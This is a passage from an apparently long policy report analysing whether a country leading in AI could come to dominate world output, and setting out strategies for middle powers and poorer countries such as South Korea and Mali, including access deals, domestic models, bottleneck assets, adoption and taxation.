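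Davidson finds technology leakage the most convincing objection. Followers already learn from announcements, published papers and the outputs of leading models. In a transformed economy, they could also buy the leader's robots and take them apart.

The leading country's own companies would do much to spread the technology. AI that can do engineering and management is most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and manual workers, and no single country has most of these. Davidson estimates that the world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. If capital is distributed across countries as output is, about $300 trillion is outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to the owners of that capital.

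If German factories used American AI to start making robots, those robots would build more robots in Germany, so each generation would start out near the last one. Davidson therefore expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, even if the United States has a big lead in AI.

Foreign production would narrow the output gap directly, because a factory in Germany adds to German output whoever owns it. It would also let German engineers study the new machines, although they would learn less if AI did all the adapting and repairing.

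The gap in income could still be wide. A single American supplier of advanced AI could charge a monopoly price and take most of the gain, whereas competition between suppliers might leave most of it with the German firms. One participant in the discussion doubted that competition would protect the buyers, because very capable AI systems would be good at coordinating their prices. American companies could also use their profits to buy up foreign factories over time. Davidson's answer to these worries is that foreign governments could tax any economic activity within their borders.

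### What it would take to stop the leaks

The American government could forbid AI companies to sell abroad. The companies would then lose much of their revenue, and Chinese companies could win their customers. A ban would make Americans poorer in the short run in exchange for a larger share of future world output.

Companies would not limit foreign sales on their own. An AI company that sells to a German manufacturer earns the whole price, but the knowledge that leaks out reduces the entire United States' future share of the world economy. The government could in principle allow such sales only at a price high enough to compensate for the leak, but officials would have to estimate that price for a vast number of deals. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading.

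Many Americans would also object to making other democracies poorer so that their own country could dominate. Davidson thinks such an attempt is most likely if an American-led alliance extends today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group might also seize power and use obedient AI systems to run the government and block trade. The American record so far suggests that ordinary governments would struggle to keep such restrictions in place. The US government has repeatedly tightened and loosened its rules on chip sales to China, and its order against foreign use of Anthropic's newest models lasted less than three weeks.

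### A precedent for excluding allies

If an alliance outgrew the rest of the world, some of its members could then form a smaller alliance and outgrow the others. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of output. If 51 of them trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to join the first alliance.

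Davidson suggests several reasons why it might not stop them. A shared ideology could hold the alliance together, AI might let the members make binding promises, or they might take the risk. If a single country outgrew the world, its government could prevent any part of the country from breaking away.

That last reply does not help an alliance, which is the only group that already has a majority. The United States produces almost half of the output of the bloc Davidson describes, so it and any one of its allies would together produce most of it. European countries would have good reason to keep some trade with outsiders, which would also keep technology flowing to them.

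Davidson sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop a leader from pulling ahead. They might do so merely because they expect to be left behind. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that a race driven by belief in an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage would itself endanger American security.

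### Secrecy when AI does the research

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, expects much less leakage than Davidson does. In the 2019 essay, Kokotajlo imagined competing projects that can use every published innovation as well as their own secret ones. If nine projects each make ten innovations a year and publish them all, while a tenth makes twelve and publishes none, then after two years each of the nine can use 180 innovations and the tenth can use 204. The tenth project is ahead even though it produces only about an eighth of the world's innovations.

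The lead in this example equals only about three months of the other projects' combined work. But it grows every year, and would grow faster if having more innovations also sped up research. Rivals could respond by withholding their own work from the leader. Kokotajlo thought this was unlikely to succeed, because sharing AI research within a coalition is harder than agreeing on a trade embargo.

If leaks and spying kept their usual pace while technology advanced 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of three years at the low end of that range, or four months at the high end, would be equivalent to a 30-year lead at the old pace. On these assumptions, Kokotajlo put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

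Kokotajlo, replying to Davidson on LessWrong in 2025, added that automating AI research would make leaks much rarer. If AI systems did all the research inside a data centre, a rival could not hire the researchers or plant a human spy among them. The leader's more advanced AI would also help keep hackers out. Kokotajlo concluded that a lead of months might be enough even for a small country such as Israel, provided nobody attacked or blockaded it.

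Davidson agreed that spying would become harder, but thought that spies and hackers account for only a small part of diffusion. OpenAI's rivals probably learned more from its announcement and sale of reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 supports this view, since DeepSeek developed it from a public announcement and its own earlier research. Automating research would not close such channels unless the leader also stopped selling its best products. A successful theft might also matter more than it does today, because the thief would get a model that can do new research as well as the research already done.

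Even if followers had the leader's products, they might be unable to copy them in time. Davidson had assumed that both sides would have similarly good AI for taking products apart, while Kokotajlo imagined a period when only the leader had it. Davidson estimated that if AI research sped up as much as Kokotajlo expects, a six-month lead could mean a millionfold difference in effective compute. That might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. Davidson conceded that Germany, with AI six months out of date, could plausibly be too slow to catch up during that period.

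### When software gains level off

Davidson's main answer is that the period would end. How long it lasts depends on how much better algorithms get as research accumulates. Suppose that every doubling of all the research done so far makes algorithms 2^r times as efficient, and that more efficient algorithms let the same chips run proportionally more AI researchers. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

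2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, each takes 35% longer, and progress slows down. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that estimates from past research leave a good chance that the value is above one, though it could be below.

AI progress cannot keep accelerating on a fixed number of chips, because algorithms eventually approach the best possible. Once the leader's progress levels off, a follower six months behind will soon have AI that is almost as good. If the expansion of factories and robots still has years to go, the follower can join it before the leader owns most of them.

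Kokotajlo doubts there would be such a pause. Factories would start to multiply while AI was still improving, and the leader could have more than half of the useful industrial capacity by the time a follower's AI caught up. *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* describes how this might begin. Car factories would switch to making robots, much as factories switched to making weapons in past wars, and AI might coach unskilled workers by phone through the construction.

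### How fast factories could multiply

The disagreement therefore depends on how fast physical capital can double. The table shows the share of the world's industrial capital a leader would have after a head start, if it began with a quarter and other countries' capital stayed the same.

| Leader's capital doubles every | Share after 6 months | Share after 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 32% | 57% |
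| 3 months | 57% | 99% |
| 1 month | 96% | almost 100% |

A six-month lead is enough for the leading country to reach a majority of the world's capital only if its capital doubles about every four months or faster. A country starting with half a percent of the world's capital, roughly Israel's share of output, would need to double its capital every 24 days.

The best available estimate is much slower. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used data on American industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains the method. Binder uses government tables of what each industry buys from every other to calculate how long an economy would take to reproduce all its machines, buildings and equipment if it were not limited by the supply of human workers.

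This is an estimate of how fast a fully automated economy could grow with current production methods. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on an effective altruism forum objected that the analysis shows such growth is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. Permits, shortages of particular minerals or a lack of good robots could slow growth, while new production methods could speed it up.

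*The industrial explosion* gives reasons to expect industry to lag behind software. AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while robot technology takes perhaps one to four years, and building a robot takes longer than copying a program. Davidson expects capital to double about once a year just after AGI arrives. At that pace, a leader with a quarter of the world's capital would have to exclude everyone else from this growth for 19 months to reach half, and for almost five years to reach 90%.

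Davidson uses similar arithmetic to ask whether a single company could outgrow the world. A company with $1 trillion of self-reproducing capital and a nine-month monopoly on advanced AI would need its capital to double every month to reach $512 trillion, more than the $400 trillion in the rest of the world. A company could refuse sales that helped its rivals more easily than a country could, since it would not have to coordinate thousands of separate businesses. Davidson considers it plausible but unlikely that a company would outgrow the world, partly because governments would probably intervene.

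### Do larger economies grow faster?

Davidson's equation assumes that doubling a country's output also doubles its growth rate. If doubling output raised the growth rate by only 41%, the larger country's output in the example above would be about 3 times the smaller country's after 45 years, instead of 11 times. If size made no difference to growth, it would still be twice the smaller country's.

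A country's size seems to have little effect on how fast it grows today. Singapore and Taiwan raised their productivity much faster than the United States in the late twentieth century, because small countries can use ideas from everywhere. A leader's size would make it grow faster than its followers only if most of its new ideas stayed within its borders. Secrecy therefore slows the followers' copying and also makes the leader's size a growth advantage.

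Sytsma's model of two competing blocs shows how an advantage could grow even if technology does leak. Let *x* be the leader's advantage in the quality of its AI and *z* its advantage in deployment, both on a logarithmic scale. After the initial head start ends, and if hardware is plentiful, the two change at the rates

change in x = λₓx + βz

change in z = ρx + λ_z z.

Negative values of λₓ and λ_z mean that each advantage would fade by itself, for example because the follower copies. β measures how much the leader learns from wider deployment, and ρ how much better AI speeds up deployment. When both advantages would fade by themselves, they still grow if

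βρ > λₓλ_z.

In one of Sytsma's examples, each advantage fades at 20% a year, and β and ρ are both 0.9. The left side is 0.81 and the right side is 0.04, so the leader pulls away. In another example, each advantage fades at 25% a year, β is 0.05, and ρ is 0.1. The left side is 0.005 and the right side is 0.0625, so the follower catches up.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different values. The follower was on course to catch up in only 20% to 24% of them. The leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39% to 62% of them, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. Of these extreme cases, 96% used values that made a lead in AI quality widen by itself, as it might if AI did the research.

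These percentages are not probabilities, and Sytsma does not present them as forecasts. Sytsma drew λₓ evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so five eighths of the simulations began with the assumption that a lead in quality widens by itself. The ranges for β and ρ also favour divergence. Even if a quality lead fades as fast as Sytsma allowed, the gap would widen in about 65% of the combinations within those ranges if hardware were plentiful. The model leaves out trade in goods and services, so it cannot test Davidson's argument that selling AI abroad would spread the new factories around the world.

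### Energy and materials from space

Growth on Earth would eventually slow even for a leader with perfect secrecy. Coefficient Giving's technical note on catch-up growth points out that reinvesting output in machines makes a takeoff possible but does not determine its size, because land, energy or materials may run short. Followers could catch up once the leader neared the limits of technology, and its dominance would be temporary.

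Davidson argues that the leader could avoid this by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the rest could have far more energy than all the others combined. If countries claimed these resources in proportion to their output, a leader with 90% of world output would get 90% of them. Its share would not rise, but followers could no longer catch up just by learning the same technology.

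A country could also become dominant through space if the first to arrive could take nearly everything. A country with 60% of world output might then end up with more than 90% of the solar system's resources. Davidson leaves open whether this would happen. Other countries would have strong reasons to prevent it, and the leader would need to arrive before they had the technology to follow.

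## Proposals for follower countries

A country without its own frontier AI cannot keep other countries' AI from affecting it. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that such countries may therefore face the risks of AI but miss most of the gains. Criminals can use AI against people anywhere, and an Italian manufacturer loses orders if a foreign rival uses AI to cut prices. But Italy gets the benefits only if its firms have access to the best models and use them well. Americans are also better protected, because their government can tax the leading AI companies and share the proceeds.

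Leicht expects people in these countries to keep getting richer at about today's pace, but the leading economies to grow so much faster that the rest have little influence. The argument assumes that AI transforms economies and that its most advanced developers keep a decisive advantage. It is much weaker if AI adds less than one percentage point a year to growth, as the OECD's simulations suggest.

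Leicht writes mainly for middle powers, countries such as Germany, Japan and South Korea that have advanced industry but not the best AI. These countries could secure access to foreign models, build their own, hold assets that the leading country needs, or concentrate on using AI well.

### Trading data centres for access

Access agreements address the risk that the leader will withhold its models. Leicht's *Cut Off* (May 2026) predicted that access to frontier AI would soon be scarce and selective. Its main proposal is that middle powers offer American developers sites, electricity or funding for data centres in exchange for guaranteed access to the models. The developers need more computing power, and the United States would lose some if it broke the deal. A country that hosts American military bases or supplies vital exports might get a guarantee without building anything.

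In *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion* (Forethought), Davidson proposes that governments ask for the same commercial terms as American companies get. They could also invest heavily in publicly traded AI companies in return for access. But a government that buys existing shares pays the previous shareholders, not the company, so it would have to negotiate guaranteed access separately.

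No country has yet tested such an agreement in a dispute with Washington. A contract with Anthropic would not have overridden the US government's June order to cut off foreign users. Leicht concedes elsewhere that economic interests do not reliably bind the current administration. A foreign data centre would still give the company a stronger reason to lobby against such an order. However, data centres use the host country's electricity and sometimes anger residents, who have protested against their rapid spread in the Malaysian state of Johor.

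### Building a domestic model

A country with its own frontier model would not need anyone's permission to use it. Leicht (2026) estimates in *The Moonshot* that a coalition starting with the European Union, Canada and Australia could build one for about $500 billion over four years.

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced Nvidia chips and their data centres | $275–300 billion |
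| Measures to limit public opposition, such as electricity subsidies | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Compute to use before the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies' teams and technology | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign AI agents | $3 billion |

These figures are informed guesses. The largest part of the staff budget, $40 billion for 3,000 technical staff, is $3.3 million per person per year. Leicht thinks the project would have to pay this much in cash because it could not offer the valuable shares that American developers do.

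The United States could block the chips or offer individual members a better deal if they left. Leicht concludes that the project will probably never happen. Replying in *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj warns that such a high price may become an excuse for doing nothing.

Leicht also rejects the cheaper aim of staying a few months behind the frontier. If the leader keeps its best models secret, followers cannot learn from them, and if it sells them freely, followers can buy them instead of building their own. But access may also be partial and unreliable. A domestic model a few months behind would then be useful insurance against an interruption like the 18-day loss of Fable 5.

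National programmes are far smaller than Leicht's project, as Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) shows. Noetra, a Japanese initiative to build models for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. That is less than 1% of Leicht's three million, though Noetra's chips are a newer generation. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven large AI data centres, with up to €10 billion of public money. South Korea's science ministry reports that four Korean models from the first half of 2026 made Epoch AI's list of notable models, but none matches the best American or Chinese ones.

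These programmes show that middle powers can produce good models, but not that they can reach the frontier. China is better evidence that a follower can stay within months of the frontier, but it spends much more. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), which proposes a joint project for mid-sized economies, estimated that China would spend nearly $100 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025.

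The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* calls the pursuit of complete self-sufficiency a potential "development trap". A country that builds everything itself gives up the savings of a global market and has less to spend on health and education. The World Bank prefers open models running on computing centres that neighbouring countries share. A weakness of this approach is that the share of notable new models that are open has been falling since 2020.

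Protecting a domestic model from competition could do further damage. Leicht argues that if a government makes its firms use a worse model, they will fall behind foreign rivals and need protection too. South Korea and Taiwan sheltered young industries successfully, but their economies were growing faster than the rest of the world. A slow-growing country would find it harder to reopen its markets later.

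### Public orders instead of subsidies

Brookings recommends that middle powers concentrate on AI for hospitals, electricity grids, railways and factories, where customers may care more about who controls a system than about its price. Governments would commit to buying from suppliers within the coalition, and the suppliers could then borrow against those orders. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and building work. Committing 1% of that would give suppliers €20 billion a year in orders, twice the public money on offer for the data centres.

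The precedent is Airbus, which shows that European governments can build a world-class company together. Airbus had capital, responsibility for delivering aircraft, and customers with binding orders. Gaia-X, a European cloud-computing project, had little capital and nobody in charge of delivering a product, and it never produced a rival to the American providers. The comparison with Airbus is imperfect because an airliner sells for decades, while an AI model can be out of date within months. Public services could end up committed to inferior systems, and world trade rules limit how far governments can favour their own suppliers.

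### Holding something the leader needs

Follower countries can also lack bargaining power, which assets such as ASML's chipmaking machines and South Korea's high-bandwidth memory can provide. Leicht advises countries to strengthen their hold on such bottlenecks and on the factories that would turn AI's designs into robots and medicines. Even if an AI system could design a drug in a day, people would still have to test and manufacture it.

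Analysts disagree about whether to use these assets as a threat. Davidson thinks that if the United States denies middle powers frontier AI, they should be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Brookings warns that using the assets to apply pressure would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. Washington could restrict their access to chips or cloud services, or use its role in their defence to pressure them. American export rules already cover some chipmaking equipment that other countries make with American technology, so an ally may not be free to sell it to China.

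Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain partnership, may limit such countries further. In August 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter stating that members could not join overlapping initiatives with conflicting expectations. The draft's immediate target seems to be a Chinese-led organisation, but its wording could also cover an independent coalition of middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it.

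Davidson also makes two more radical proposals, both supported only by argument. Allies could demand the means to destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access to its AI. They could also ask the United States to design its most powerful AI to refuse orders to crush other countries. Davidson acknowledges that a truly binding version of the second proposal would require the United States to permanently hand political and military power to AI, which Americans might consider insane.

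The American chip controls are the closest thing to a test of bargaining assets. They show that a country that controls a bottleneck can make a rival's work harder, but the United States is much less exposed to retaliation than the Netherlands or South Korea would be. A bottleneck also loses its value once the leader finds a substitute, which could happen sooner with AI that is good at engineering.

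Poor countries that export minerals have less to bargain with. According to the World Bank, mining rarely gives a country much influence unless it can also process what it extracts, and most developing countries cannot.

### Spending on adoption

A country with good access to AI can still fall behind if its firms are slow to use it. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

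Leicht recommends Denmark's "flexicurity", which lets employers dismiss workers easily but gives those workers generous temporary benefits and retraining. Denmark has long used this policy, and in 2024 it had the EU's highest share of firms using AI, though flexicurity may not be the cause. No country has tried the policy in an economy where machines were taking over most jobs.

The World Bank recommends "small AI" for poorer countries. Its *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) describes this as practical, affordable tools that run on everyday devices. The AI model itself can still be large, since a farmer with a basic phone can reach one in a distant data centre by voice call or text message.

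Some of these tools have done well in trials. In Ghana, pupils who used a text-message mathematics tutor for an hour a week gained nearly a year's worth of learning in eight months, at a cost of about $5 per pupil. In a randomised trial at 40 Kenyan health facilities, mothers with access to a chatbot learned more about health and sought care more often. In the Indian state of Telangana, farmers changed their plans in response to AI weather forecasts, and some saved as much as $560.

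Other tools worked badly outside the conditions they were designed for. A system for detecting eye disease rejected more than a fifth of nurses' photographs because the lighting in the clinics differed from the lighting in its training images. An AI business assistant in Kenya helped only firms that were already doing well. In health care, 0.2% of articles about AI measured its effect on patients or on the quality or efficiency of care.

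The trials are stronger evidence than exists for any other strategy here, but they support particular tools rather than a whole strategy for catching up. The World Bank suggests that AI could help developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. Yet it also cites an optimistic scenario in which AI raises annual growth from 1.2% to 3.6% in advanced economies, but only from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing ones. At those rates, developing countries would be richer than without AI but would catch up more slowly, taking about 55 years instead of about 25 to double their output relative to advanced economies.

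### South Korea and Mali

South Korea could start by using its position in memory chips to negotiate long-term access to several companies' models, while keeping Korean models as a fallback. It already has reliable electricity, many engineers and more robots per factory worker than the United States, so its government could immediately order AI for factories and hospitals.

Mali has few of these advantages. In sub-Saharan Africa, 32% of rural schools lack regular electricity and 68% lack consistent internet access. The region has 18% of the world's people but 0.6% of its data-centre capacity, according to the World Bank. A national data centre would compete with clinics and schools for scarce power and money.

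Mali might do better to start with reliable electricity and connections for those clinics and schools, and add a few inexpensive tools that it can test. When one project in Mali made a health workers' phone app more reliable, the workers became more than twice as likely to complete the expected number of home visits. If the Ghanaian tutor cost the same per pupil on a larger scale, $5 million would pay for a million pupils. But 89% of ten-year-olds in sub-Saharan Africa cannot read a simple text, so many of them would need a tutor that speaks to them in their own language.

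Electricity is also the safer investment because it is useful even if a particular AI tool fails. Unlike a phone-based tutor, it removes one of the causes of late automation. Small AI can bring benefits while power lines are being built, but it cannot replace them.

### Who would receive the income?

A country can automate its factories and still see most of the income go abroad. Forethought notes that companies selling widely useful technologies often keep only a small part of the gains, so more of the income might stay in the country. How much stays depends on who owns the factories, how the country taxes profits and whether AI suppliers compete with each other.

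Suppose a factory earns $100 million a year after paying for materials and energy, and the whole amount goes to local workers and owners. Automation doubles its earnings to $200 million. Workers now receive $20 million, a foreign AI company charges $80 million, and the owners make a profit of $100 million.

| Arrangement after automation | Income that stays in the country |
|---|---|
| Foreign owners, no tax on profits | $20 million |
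| Foreign owners, 25% tax on profits | $45 million |
| Half foreign and half local owners, 25% tax on profits | $83 million |
| Local owners | $120 million |
| Local owners, and competition cuts the AI fee to $20 million | $180 million |

In the first three cases the country receives less from the factory than before, even though the factory earns twice as much. Workers who lose their jobs may find others, which would make up some of the loss. Local ownership keeps more of the income in the country than a tax does, but somebody has to pay for the shares. Competition between AI suppliers adds another $60 million, so a country has good reason not to depend on just one.

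Governments often give up tax revenue to attract investment. India, for example, has announced a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud providers and data-centre operators. The World Bank warns that countries may keep outbidding one another, leaving taxpayers with much of the risk and companies with much of the profit.

A government can raise taxes once a company has built something it cannot move, such as a factory. Economists call this the "obsolescing bargain". Investors know this, so they may demand higher returns or stay away. But a foreign owner that could switch off the factory's AI from abroad would keep some bargaining power after the factory was built.

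The World Bank also advises developing countries not to tax workers more heavily than the machines that could replace them. It reports that businesses in the United States pay less than 5% tax on automation equipment and software, but have paid an average of 25% on labour. Taxing the two equally would protect some jobs but make automation less attractive, and in Latham-Proença's simulation poor countries fall behind because they automate late. A tax on the profits of automated factories would raise money with less effect on the choice between workers and machines, provided the owners could not shift those profits abroad.
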